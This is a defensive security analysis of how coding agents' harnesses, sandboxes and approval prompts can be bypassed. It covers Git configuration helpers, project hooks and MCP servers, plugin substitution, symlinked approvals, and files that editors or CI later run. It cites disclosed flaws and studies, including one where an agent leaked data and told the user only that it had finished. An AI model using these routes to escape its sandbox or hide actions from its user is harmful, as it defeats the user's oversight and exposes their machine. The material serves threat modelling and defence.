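Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* rejects that division of responsibility. It argues that vendors must fix software that runs an attacker's program because it looks for programs in an unsafe place, and that several other developer tools have already fixed this problem. Cursor fixed it in August 2026. Cursor's earlier statement was about eligibility for a reward, which is a narrower question than whether the product needs fixing.

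Google makes a similar distinction. Willison (2025) noted in November that Google's known issues for Antigravity included code execution through prompt injection of its browser agent. Google did not reward reports of this issue but was working on a fix.

Google and the security company Pillar disagreed about the severity of two vulnerabilities in Google's Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes ways past the limits of four coding agents and quotes Google's decisions on these two, which affected only Antigravity. Google accepted both as valid vulnerabilities but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. It explained that attacking one of them would require social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing an injection. The paper lists fixes for its other five findings but none for these two.

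One side argues that coding agents routinely handle untrusted material, including documentation, issues and dependencies, so a threat model should trace what the agent writes to the programs that later use it. Both sides accept that the attacks work, but they disagree about how often a developer will trust a poisoned repository, and neither gives a figure.

These classifications also affect who hears about a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a flaw that the security company Manifold reported to Cursor, which closed the report as informative. By Manifold's account, Cursor objected that the user had to open an attacker's repository and that Manifold had not demonstrated a way around workspace trust. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. Cursor fixed the flaw but published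 no advisory, so a team that relies on advisories to decide when to update would not have been warned that its version was affected.

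## Routes through programs that the agent or its software starts

Once a team has decided whom to trust, it can search its diagram for routes. The shortest ones go through programs that the agent or its harness starts. An inventory of those programs needs to record what determines which instructions each one runs. This is seldom clear from the program's name, as the test runner in the failing-test example shows.

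| Class of program | What makes it start | What decides which instructions run |
|---|---|---|
| Open shell | A request from the model | The command that the model writes |
| Permitted command | A request from the model | The command's options as well as its name |
| Interpreter, build tool or test runner | A request from the model, often for a good reason | The code in the project |
| Background command | The harness's own routine | The harness, plus any configuration the program reads |
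| Server, plugin or skill | An entry in a configuration file or an earlier installation | The entry and the code it points to |

The model's behaviour matters less towards the bottom of the table. An adversary has to steer the model to misuse an open shell, but a poisoned test runs when the agent gets an ordinary request to run the tests. In the last two rows, code can run before the user types anything, so even a model that resists every injection might give no protection.

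### Commands that the model chooses

An open shell is a tool that runs any command the model writes, so anyone who plants text that the model follows can also control what runs. Nobody can usefully list every program such a tool might start, so the inventory should record whether an approval prompt, a classifier, a sandbox or nothing stands between the command and the host.

Many harnesses restrict shell access by permitting some commands in advance, usually ones that appear only to read. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) explains that this is weaker than it looks because an allowlist matches the text of a command, while the program interprets its options. Some options make a command that normally displays information write files or start another program.

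Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5*, describes an attack through Git on Codex's command-line version. Codex treated one Git command as safe because people normally use it to view past changes, but the command could also write to a file. An adversary who had steered the agent could use it to alter Git's configuration so that Git would run the attacker's program the next time the user entered another routine Git command. According to Fogel, the attack needed no approval and bypassed the sandbox.

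Another Codex flaw bypassed the approval prompt but not the filesystem sandbox, according to OpenAI's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591*. Codex could run a file-writing Git command without asking the user, and the command could alter configuration that later made Codex start an attacker's server. The sandbox's default settings on macOS and Linux could still block writes outside the permitted locations. An inventory should therefore record whether each permitted command skips the approval prompt, the sandbox or both.

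### Programs that run the project's code

An interpreter, such as Python's, runs any program it is given. Commey concludes that no check on its arguments can make an interpreter safe. Build tools and test runners pose much the same problem, except that their instructions usually come from files in the project.

Valente's research agent, Ark, is a small example of an agent with a fixed test command. Ark gives the model five tools. Three of them list, read and search files using the harness's own code, and the model supplies only a path or search text. The fourth ends the task by returning a proposed change, which the harness checks and, if the user approves, applies with Git. The fifth runs the project's tests, and the model can't give it any arguments.

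The fixed command therefore rules out the open shell and the misused option for this tool, and it takes very little code. The project's files still determine what runs, so test code that an outsider planted would run the first time the agent tested the project, possibly before the model had proposed a change. Ark's file tools reject paths outside its working copy, but the test process can open files without using those tools.

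An adversary wouldn't need an injection to start the tests, because Ark's system prompt instructs the model to run them when a task involves fixing or confirming behaviour, as most maintenance tasks do.

Ark's approval step could let a careful reader catch harmful code in a change that the model proposed, but it doesn't cover test code that came with the project. In six of the ten benchmark tasks, Valente found the same sequence: list files, read them, propose a change, apply it and run the tests. A user who approves a change in that sequence also approves running it moments later.

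Removing the test tool would close the route, but the agent would lose its main way of checking its work. Running the tests in a sandbox is better, because it limits the damage without anyone having to judge whether the tests are harmless.

### Background commands and GitSpawn

Harnesses also run commands themselves. Many call Git at startup so that they can include the current branch and the list of changed files in the context. Because the model didn't request these commands, there is no tool call for the permission system to check.

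On 1 September 2026 the security company Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws of this kind, together called GitSpawn, in seven command-line agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that a repository's configuration can name a helper program that Git starts when it looks for changed files. An agent that runs Git in an attacker's folder may therefore start the attacker's program, outside the sandbox and with the user's privileges.

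| Agent | When the attacker's program ran | State of the fix on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | One path fixed in version 2.1.196, another still open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | While it collected information from Git | Fixed in command-line version 0.131.0 and in the desktop apps |
| Cursor | During a background call to Git | Fixed |
| goose | When the user started a code review, before any call to the model | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
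| Grok Build | On the user's first keystroke | Open in version 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Open in version 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user had logged in | Open in version 0.22.3 |

The vendors' own records confirm the main points for two of these agents. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), the Git process that gathers material for goose's reviews ran without a sandbox and outside the agent's permission system, so even a user who had chosen to approve every tool call would have seen no prompt. OpenAI's text in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) describes a program that ran outside Codex's sandbox without prompting the user.

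An ordinary clone doesn't expose a developer to GitSpawn, because it leaves out the source repository's local configuration. The folder has to arrive another way, such as in a shared archive or on a USB stick. The developer in the failing-test example cloned the project and would have been safe from these flaws, but a colleague who received the same folder as an archive might not have been. Until users could update, OpenAI advised them not to open archives or copied folders that preserved an attacker's configuration.

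Cloning isn't a general defence, though. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Cursor flaw that the company closed as informative worked from a cloned repository. Commands could run before the trust prompt and outside the sandbox, even when the user had switched the sandbox on. The flaw was in a feature meant to keep the agent away from the developer's working files. In Copilot's command-line agent, according to GCVE's *GHSA-9CCR-R5HG-74GF* (2026), Git could discover a second repository nested inside the project and run a program named in that repository's configuration.

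VS Code had the same problem in 2021, and Microsoft fixed it by not running Git operations until the user trusted the folder. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code in November 2025, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version from June 2026.

paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, argues that Anthropic's later fix removes dangerous settings from individual calls to Git instead of holding back all the calls. If so, every new feature that calls Git needs the same treatment. The path that remained open in September ran through a cloud review feature that Anthropic had added after the first fix. paddo infers this design partly from Manifold's wording, and Anthropic's release notes don't describe it. OpenAI's records lend some support to the general worry, since they cover three different Git settings that led to code execution. One of them, in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593*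 (2026), let an attacker's program run when a user opened a folder in Codex's desktop app.

Waiting for the user's trust seems the sounder design because it also covers settings that nobody has thought to list. paddo did find the original path closed in Claude Code 2.1.259, but tested only its non-interactive mode.

These flaws were evidently not hard to find. Vendors returned five of Manifold's reports as duplicates of earlier reports by other people, and OpenAI credited three unrelated groups for its three records.

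### Servers and settings supplied by the project

Holding back background commands until the user accepts the trust prompt doesn't help afterwards. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what Codex and Claude Code can run between acceptance and the user's first request.

Codex has a second check for hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set points in a session. It fingerprints each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it, much as Immersive Labs proposed for configuration files in Claude Code. The fingerprint doesn't cover the contents of any script that the definition points to.

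The researchers then found a way to run code without a hook, using MCP servers that the project defines. Adversa AI had already reported this method in four other agents. Codex started such a server when the researchers opened a trusted project, even if the model never used it. In *CVE-2025-61260*, Mill and Vanunu (2025) had reported an earlier case of command injection in Codex through a project's configuration.

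In Claude Code, the researchers used project settings to change where the harness looked for programs, so a routine call to Git started a program from the repository instead. This attack belongs in two rows of the inventory because it involves both a background command and a configuration file. Datadog Security Labs points out that any program can give its own meaning to the environment variables it receives, so no list of dangerous variables can be complete.

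Attackers already use this kind of route. The same article cites fake recruiters who persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and three malicious npm packages that installed hooks in Claude Code. Datadog's main advice is that developers should treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment with no valuable credentials. Datadog sells a monitoring product for coding agents, but this advice doesn't depend on it.

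### Plugins and skills

A plugin is an add-on that may bundle commands, hooks, servers and skills. Red Hat (2026) warns that every component of a Claude Code plugin has the user's full permissions. One component can also call another, so the user may end up running a script or server they never considered when they agreed to install the plugin. An inventory that lists only the plugin's name will leave out these scripts and servers.

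Plugins can also change after review, so some marketplaces pin each plugin by recording the identifier of the exact version reviewed. According to *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would install it without any action by the user. Four days later, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw. Microsoft had not released a fix, and Google didn't plan one because it was retiring Gemini CLI. The attacker must first control the repository of a plugin that the victim uses, but AIR had previously reported hijacks of 925 skills through their repositories.

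A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that the agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, divide the threats from skills into seven categories and 19 more specific scenarios. The categories fall into three layers:

| Layer | Categories of threat |
|---|---|
| Reaching users and gaining authority | Supply chain compromise; consent abuse |
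| Acting once the skill is active | Prompt injection; code execution; data theft |
| Spreading beyond the session or agent | Persistence in memory or configuration files; propagation to other agents |

The code execution category covers more than one entry in an inventory. If the model runs a script because of a skill's text, it does so through the shell, and the shell's controls apply. Datadog Security Labs had found earlier that some skills could run commands before the model saw their text. In that case the harness starts the program, so the model's caution cannot prevent it.

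Li and colleagues compare skills with two older ways of extending a model. Plugins for ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew in 2024, ran on their providers' servers and had to pass a review. MCP servers may run on the user's machine and need no review, but they present the model with defined operations. Skills combine free-form instructions with scripts that may run locally, and the main community marketplaces don't require a security review either. Li and colleagues cite a scan that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. Vulnerabilities can be accidental, so this isn't an estimate of how many skills are malicious.

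They argue that the most severe threats come from the structure of skills and that incremental measures alone can't remove them. That may be right about the mixing of instructions and data, but their own comparison suggests that better harnesses could still help. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API and can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code. Their stronger objection is that skills aren't required to declare which files or network connections they need. Without a binding declaration, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough.

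### Names and objects

Commey offers a way to review the completed inventory. Many controls check a name, such as a path or the text of a command, which a later step turns into an object, such as the file that the operating system opens. Attacks become possible when what takes effect differs from what the check approved. Plugin4Shell is an example, since the pinned identifier was a name and the code that arrived was the object.

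File-system specialists have known about the problem for decades. Commey argues that with coding agents it now recurs at every layer of the agents' tools, and that an adversary can steer the agent into creating the misleading names itself. Commey distinguishes five layers, each of which suggests a question for the inventory.

| Layer | Name that the check inspects | Object that takes effect | Question to ask |
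|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | The path as written | The file that the system opens | Could the path lead to a different file? |
| Arguments | The text of the command | What the program does with all its options | Can an option make it write a file or start a program? |
| Repository configuration | The repository's files | The code that Git runs because of them | Which repository will Git find, and what can its settings start? |
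| Files for other tools | The file's location in the workspace | The program that another tool runs later | How does that tool recognise the files it acts on? |
| Approvals | The request that the user saw | The request that the harness carries out | Can anything change after the user answers? |

One flaw can involve several layers. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a flaw that the security company Wiz discovered. According to Commey, a file in the project was really a link to a file in the user's home folder, and the approval prompt showed only the link's name. The user could approve what looked like a change to the project and alter a file outside it. The path check and the human check both failed because they relied on the same name.

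An agent can also exceed what the user approved, even if the approval prompt was accurate. Suppose a user reads the changes and approves a commit. If the harness records only that the agent may commit, the agent could commit twice or change the contents before committing. An approval should therefore apply only to the contents the user reviewed, and only once.

The distinction helps less with the other classes. An open shell may do exactly what its command says, and the danger is that an adversary chose the command. With a test runner, correctly identifying every file would not show whether the code inside was harmful. Commey accepts that checks on arguments can't confine an interpreter, and the paper's proposed system also runs such programs in a sandbox.

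GitSpawn fits the third layer because configuration determined what Git ran. But in goose, for example, no permission check inspected the call to Git. This violated complete mediation, the requirement that every action with an effect passes through the check. A reviewer should therefore first establish that an entry in the inventory has a check, and then compare what the check inspects with what takes effect. Seven of the eight flaws Commey found while testing and reviewing the paper's own prototype were gaps between names and objects, so even a team that knows the pattern should expect to find such gaps.

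## Routes through files that another program runs later

An agent can also cause code to run without starting a program itself, by writing a file that a program outside its sandbox later runs or acts on. In the IDEsaster attacks, for example, the editor acted on settings that the agent had changed.

Harmful code in a file that another program runs later can execute even when every control on the agent works correctly. The harness handles an ordinary edit and the sandbox confines the agent's commands, but neither controls the program that runs the code. In Commey's tests, a command sandbox stopped none of eight handoffs.

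Stronger isolation doesn't necessarily help. *SideKernel* (2026) runs coding agents in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine, to protect the host's running programs and unshared files. But the developer usually wants the agent's work back, so the host shares the project folder, and the host's editor opens whatever the agent left there.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found no sandbox in OpenCode, Aider or OpenClaw in July 2026, and an optional one in Claude Code. An adversary who controls an agent without a sandbox may not need to plant a file for another program to run later. That route could still matter where the user approves each command but lets file edits through automatically.

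### An inventory by consumer

A handoff's consumers are the programs that act on it. A threat modeller can list the handoffs by working backwards from the programs that will open the workspace after the agent has written to it.

| Consumer | Kind of file | When it takes effect | Whose authority | Does the agent's sandbox apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Tasks and project settings | When the folder opens, or when the user starts a task | The user's | No |
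| Editor extensions | Language environments, such as the project's own copy of Python | When the extension scans the project | The user's | No |
| Version control | Repository configuration and hooks | At the next Git command, including those that other programs issue | That of whoever started Git | Only if the agent's shell started Git |
| Package and build tools | Manifests, plugins and build recipes | During an install, a build or a dependency scan | That of whoever started the tool | Only if the agent's shell started the tool |
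| The agent's own harness | Hooks, MCP servers and permission lists | At set points in a session, or at the next launch | The user's | Often not |
| Continuous integration | Workflow files, build scripts and tests | When someone pushes a change | The service's own, usually on another machine | No |

A file's name may not show which programs use it. Zed's *worktree trust* lists what that editor holds back until the user trusts a project, including settings, tasks, MCP servers and language servers (background programs that analyse code). The list covers VS Code's task files as well as Zed's own, so Zed can act on a file that an agent wrote for a different editor. Until version 3.0.0, Cursor could run project commands from hooks in a Claude Code settings file at the end of an agent's turn, without dedicated approval, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026). A team that used only Cursor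 would have had little reason to include Claude Code's settings in its inventory.

Security tools can also run code from a workspace. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* warns that its extension may automatically start a package manager to identify a project's dependencies, and that a malicious project configuration can then run code. The extension asks the user to trust the folder first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a flaw in which a plugin for the package manager Yarn ran before the user accepted a trust dialog.

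Commey's policy protects the files that make a folder a Git repository or a Python virtual environment (a folder with a project's own interpreter and packages), whatever the folder is called. A list of protected folder names could miss some of these folders, because Git accepts a folder of any name as a repository if it contains certain files, and editors recognise virtual environments in much the same way. The policy also ignores capitalisation, because macOS does so by default.

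Git is deliberately able to start other programs. In the Git mailing list's *What is Git's Security Boundary?*, a developer calls this ability "a key extensibility feature". To protect against hostile repositories, Git by default refuses to read the configuration of a repository that belongs to another user. But a coding agent normally runs under the developer's own account, so the files it writes have the right owner. In February, GCVE (2026) published a vulnerability record titled "Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks".

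The agent's own settings deserve particular care because they can change the checks on its later actions. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that four of the five tools it examined read hooks from files inside the project. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that some hooks can approve a permission request, and advises readers to treat them as privileged code. An organisation can use centrally managed settings to block a project's hooks.

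*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, recommends that harnesses block every write by the agent to its own configuration files, even inside the workspace, without letting the user approve exceptions. Users must edit these files by hand. One reason is that hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. The inconvenience seems modest for an agent's own settings, which few tasks need to change. The same rule would be much more disruptive for build scripts, since developers routinely ask agents to edit those.

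Handoffs can also be smaller than a file. A bot might act on a single field in a form or a comment, so *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) does not treat a field as plain data if the field can trigger a later workflow.

### Pillar Security's seven findings

The series that Pillar Security began on 20 July 2026 is the broadest published survey of handoffs and the source of the dispute with Google over Antigravity. Over several months, Cohen and colleagues reproduced seven ways to get past the limits of four products.

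| Product | What acted outside the agent's limits | What it acted on | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The editor's Python extension | An interpreter in the project's virtual environment | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor's Git extension | Version-control data in a folder with an unexpected name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor's hook runner | Hook settings in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
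| Codex | Git | Configuration that a permitted command had changed | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Antigravity | The editor's task runner | A task file | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker, a service that runs software in containers | A direct request from the agent | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Features of macOS that the sandbox had failed to block | Direct use by the agent | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |

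The first five flaws are handoffs in the sense used here, but the other two work differently. Docker runs with broad privileges outside the sandbox, so an agent that could contact it could use it to do what the agent itself could not. In Antigravity, the sandbox allowed everything that was not explicitly forbidden. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes the agent as writing a file that a trusted program later runs, which fits most but not all of the series. A team that protected every configuration file in the workspace would still have been exposed to the Docker flaw.

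The Next Web also reports, citing Neowin, that Google did not patch the two Antigravity flaws. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that the security company Cymulate had described a similar method earlier in the year. Pillar then showed how many products shared the weakness.

A sandbox that keeps the agent away from saved passwords and the network prevents a good deal of harm, even if the agent can write what other systems will later read. Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that an agent with that ability was never really sandboxed. The vendors closed several of these handoffs without abandoning their sandboxes. Pillar sells a product that monitors handoffs, so it has an interest in the broad claim. The individual findings don't depend on that claim, and the vendors accepted them.

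Pillar more usefully advises asking vendors which programs on the host trust the files an agent writes, and whether the product can distinguish those files from the user's own. Few inventories record who wrote a file. Without that information, an editor has no basis for treating a task the agent added this morning differently from one the team has used for years.

### Proof files and build recipes

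Handoffs also arise in work that doesn't involve editor settings. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. A Lean file can contain small programs that construct parts of a proof, and Lean runs them during the check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that this code can perform arbitrary actions and that building a malicious library without protection can compromise the user's system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" to indicate how carefully to check them, not to describe any model's intentions.

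Numina Fuse is an application in which AI agents translate mathematics into Lean while a person supervises. Its hosted version runs the agents on a shared server, where they must not reach other users' projects or passwords. Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Numina Fuse* that the harness's own permission settings were not enough, because some built-in tools skipped the permission check and the agents that a main agent started did not inherit it.

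The team added a gate that limits shell commands, confines the agent to its own copy of the repository, and blocks writes to Git's internal files and continuous integration workflows. Only the server software around the agent may commit and push. These rules address several rows of the inventory, but they can't make a Lean file safe to build, because the agent's job is to write Lean files. So the team also put an operating-system jail around each agent process, which limits what code started by that process can access and how much of the machine it can use.

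Asher and colleagues present the jail as a design decision and report no attacks on it. The jail is part of the hosted service. The open-source desktop version runs on the user's own machine without the jail, so the same proof file can have more authority there, depending on how the user has set up Claude Code or Codex.

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, separates the dangerous step of building a submitted proof from the trusted step of checking it. It builds the proof inside a sandbox and exports the result as data. Independent checkers then validate that data outside the sandbox, where none of the submitted code can run. The guarantee still depends on the sandbox being secure and on the theorem being stated correctly.

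Build recipes are harder to contain. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes an agent that works on a fluid-flow simulator. The agent edits the code, builds it and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Some source files contain unpublished or licensed models. The compiler has to read these files, but the agent must not, because anything the agent reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

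Roy lists fifteen ways a protected file's contents could reach the agent. The harness's permission rules and its sandbox both covered two, the sandbox alone covered seven, the permission rules alone covered one, and neither covered the other five. One of those five was a build recipe. The agent is allowed to start a build, and if it can also edit the recipe, it could make the build print a protected file instead of compiling it. Roy concludes that the build files have to be trusted, which is reasonable only if the agent can't change them or choose their options. The project's instruction file could forbid such changes but couldn't prevent them.

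Roy's build runs in the same container as the agent, so the recipe isn't strictly a handoff, but the comparison with Lean is still useful. The Numina team could confine the proof checker along with the agent because a proof checker needs very little access. Roy's compiler needs access that the agent must not have, so confining the two together would either stop the build or give the agent a way to read the files.

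Roy proposes putting the protected files and the build recipe under a separate user account. The agent can then only choose which version of its code to build, and it receives a filtered reply. A person has to maintain the recipe, and a filter that returns only "pass" or "fail" withholds the error messages the agent needs. A looser filter leaks some protected lines, because compilers quote the code they reject.

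The evidence is one researcher's analysis of one setup. Roy saw the controls refuse two of the fifteen routes but did not run the other thirteen. Roy classified those using the vendor's documentation, the rules themselves and reasoning about how the shell works. The classification shows which rules apply to a route but does not measure how often an attack would succeed.

### Which programs act before review

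Developers have always written build recipes, hooks and editor tasks, and their colleagues review the changes before accepting them. An agent can be seen as one more contributor whose mistakes review will catch. This view has some merit, because a new VS Code task shows up in the list of changes, and a careful reviewer may well wonder why a fix to one test needs it. Numina Fuse also relies on review, since the agents' work reaches the main branch only when a person merges it.

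A human colleague normally writes on their own machine, where they could already run anything they liked, and other people's programs use the change only after someone has had a chance to review it. A coding agent writes directly into a folder that the developer's programs already have open, and those programs have permissions that the sandboxed agent lacks. Review can stop a harmful change from taking effect only if it happens before those programs use the file.

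Several programs use workspace files before the developer has reviewed them. An editor extension may run a virtual environment's interpreter as soon as it discovers the environment, and a hook may run when the agent's turn ends, before the developer has read its closing message. According to a change note for Git's *Documentation*, some users' command prompts call Git automatically, so Git can run in the project just because a terminal is open there. Cohen and colleagues say that a local program can pick up a new file within microseconds, but they give no measurements. The agent's own test runs and builds also come before review, because the agent uses their results to decide whether it has finished.

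Other programs run changed files between one review and the next. A developer who reads the changes before committing them can catch a bad commit hook if the hook is visible. Continuous integration then typically builds the pushed change before a colleague has approved it. The colleague's review protects the main branch, but by then the service has run the new build script with its own credentials. Review works best for files that take effect only after the merge, such as a script that publishes a release.

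A reviewer may also never see the file. According to Git's documentation, cloning a repository does not copy its hooks or configuration. This protects colleagues from an altered hook, but it also suggests that these files are not in the project's recorded history, which is where a reviewer would look for changes. Projects usually leave virtual environments out of the history too, so a reviewer could read an entire pull request without seeing a change to any of these files.

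Agents can also add code faster than a person can read it. The Numina team's largest project, a formal proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in geometry, ended with a phase outside Fuse in which agents added about 592,000 lines in 12 days, roughly a third of them copied from other branches. Asher and colleagues calculate that an engineer reading 10,000 lines a day would need two months to read a project of that size. They recommend that people concentrate on definitions, the main theorems and the final release. This may be a sensible way to check the mathematics, but it would leave most of the code that runs during a build unread. When an agent repairs a single test, a developer can reasonably be expected to read the whole change.

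NVIDIA's guidance treats faulty or manipulated output from an agent as the user's responsibility. This works for source code that the user reads and then chooses to run, but it is much less convincing for a file that another program has already acted on.

Teams can arrange for developers to see an agent's changes before other programs use them, instead of asking for more careful reading. Fuse gives each agent its own copy of the repository on the server and submits the work as a pull request. A developer could do the same locally and, by not opening the agent's copy in an editor, see the changes before most programs on the host read them. Any altered Git configuration or hooks would stay in that copy. The test runner has to run before review, so it could run inside the sandbox with the agent.

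Isolating the editor is awkward because many developers want to watch the agent's edits as they appear. NVIDIA recommends that these developers run the whole editor and everything it starts in the sandbox, with the editor under a separate user account where possible.

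## Checking a suspected route from end to end

An inventory of programs and handoffs gives a team a list of suspected routes. In the failing-test example, the agent can write the project's editor settings and the editor acts on them, so an outsider's text might reach the host that way. But the harness may ask for approval before that write, or the editor may ignore the setting. A team that treats every suspected route as real will spend much of its effort on problems it doesn't have.

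### Candidate and confirmed routes

The threat model in *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an authorised audit before release. The auditor may read the project's source code, configuration and documentation, and run the project in a controlled environment. Reading this material can reveal a candidate route from something an attacker controls to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, but it doesn't establish that an attack would work. Confirming the route requires an attack that enters through an interface a real attacker would have, such as an uploaded file or a retrieved document. A separate program, the verifier, then checks the outcome, so the tester can't simply declare success.

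The rule about interfaces matters because an auditor has much more access than an outsider and can easily use it without noticing. If the auditor puts a dangerous value into the settings file by hand, the test shows only that the editor acts on that value, not whether an outsider's text could get the agent to write it.

The verifier matters because an agent's own account of a session is poor evidence. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, tested 43 attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra, and only one ever worked. When it did, the agent sent the data to the attacker and told the user only that it had finished the task.

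Liang and colleagues checked all five candidates their system reported for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Two were valid, one was a real vulnerability outside the benchmark's scope, and two were false alarms. Five candidates are too few to estimate a general rate.

In a larger study, *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) scanned 211,575 pairs of skills for those that were acceptable separately but had a dangerous set of abilities together. The scanner flagged 22% of the pairs. A human audit of 200 flagged cases suggested that about 18% were real risks. This figure is approximate because one person did the audit after seeing two language models' verdicts, but the audit evidently rejected most of the cases.

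### The Takedown study

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) followed routes from end to end in eight widely used coding agents. They assumed two adversaries. One controls files inside the workspace but can't reach the rest of the machine. The other has no access to the machine and waits for the user or the agent to retrieve hostile material, such as a web page.

The researchers began by surveying each agent's capabilities, including optional features, and sketched how an attack might get from an entry point to serious harm. They then watched the agents at work, recording the messages between harness and model and looking for changes to the workspace's settings. They read the code last. Five of the agents were open source, and similarities between products helped the researchers interpret the closed ones. For two agents, part of the code was on the vendor's servers, so the researchers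 had to rely on observation there.

The study found 15 security issues, five of which concerned how a harness splits a command into parts before checking it. By combining issues, the researchers ran commands of their choice through five agents and stole files from outside the workspace through four, all without user approval.

In one case, text from a web page led the agent to change a workspace setting that controlled approvals, and the harness then ran a command without approval. An auditor who checked only the file tool or only the command tool would have missed the problem, because the edit looked like an ordinary change inside the workspace and the approval prompt appeared to work.

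Lee and colleagues anonymised the products because disclosure to the vendors was still under way, and they gave no version numbers. Two of the issues already had fixes and CVE identifiers. The products have changed since the study appeared in September 2025, so readers can't use the results to determine whether a particular agent is vulnerable today. All 15 issues came from five of the agents, but the other three aren't necessarily safe, because the published list leaves out behaviour that vendors regarded as intended.

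### Why tools need checking together

Reviewers usually examine an agent's tools one at a time. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes two tools that would pass such a review. The first checks settings files and writes a report, but has no network access. The second sends a summary file to a team's server, but isn't permitted to read credentials. If the report contains a password and the agent passes the report to the second tool, the password leaves the machine. Neither tool contains malicious code, and only a file in the workspace connects them, so a test can reveal the problem only if both tools use the same workspace.

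Shah and Kathrotia built a set of 560 tasks to measure how often agents complete such chains. In 360 tasks the chain was harmful, such as one that stole credentials or altered Git hooks, and the other 200 were ordinary work. Some of the harmful chains involved three or four tools, so a reviewer who tested every pair of tools could still have missed them.

Two automatic checks tested whether an attack had succeeded. One compared snapshots of the file system from before and after the run. The other listened on the test machine for a canary token, a unique string whose arrival shows that data has leaked. In 30 tasks the harm would appear only after the session ended, so a second container ran the project's automated build to check for it. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused the delayed harm in eight of those tasks. Handoffs often take effect late too, so a test that stops when the agent stops would score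 them as safe.

Without defences, each successive version of Google's Gemini Flash tested completed more of the harmful chains, from 72.9% for version 3.5 to 79.4% for 3.7 and 84.5% for 3.8. These figures cover 354 tasks, because usage limits interrupted the other six. Shah and Kathrotia call this trend a scaling law, which is a lot to claim from three models in one family. They plausibly attribute it to better planning and recovery from errors, which help a model finish any long task, harmful or not.

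The averages also depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash weakened encryption settings in every task that called for it, but set up a hidden network channel in only 5.7% of the tasks that called for one. The paper's main purpose was to test its own defence, CompGuard, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the undefended runs.

Five scanners that examine one tool at a time flagged none of the 32 tools in the harmful chains. The tools were harmless individually, and 100 of the ordinary tasks used the same 32, so a scanner that rejected them would have blocked useful work. One of the scanners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as reviewers, both old models by now, but a stronger reviewer would still have had only one tool to look at. Approving every tool separately therefore shows very little about what an agent can do with all of them.

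### How a check can mislead

Even when a harmful result appears in a test of two tools, the combination may not have caused it. A control run, which repeats the test without the suspected cause, can show whether it did.

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on 150 cases. Each case paired a skill that finds something with a skill that acts on it, and they counted a success only if the second skill changed the item the first had found. Wang and colleagues used the same request throughout, to download and run a program, and varied only the skills available to the model.

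| Skills available | Harmful result in Xie and colleagues' test | Compliance in Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Control run | 0% | 94% |
| One skill of the pair | 0% or 1.4%, depending on the skill | 67% or 61%, depending on the skill |
| An unrelated pair | Not tested | 67% |
| The suspect pair | 33.6% | 61% |

In Xie and colleagues' test, harm was almost absent unless both skills were present, which is good evidence that the combination caused it. In Wang and colleagues' test, models complied most often when they had no skills. A team that had run only the suspect pair in that test would have seen 61% compliance and blamed the skills for a result that the request alone produced.

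The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues used a request that already spelled out the harmful act, while Xie and colleagues gave the agent a normal-sounding task that involved both skills. In their control, Wang and colleagues also measured what models said in reply, without giving them tools.

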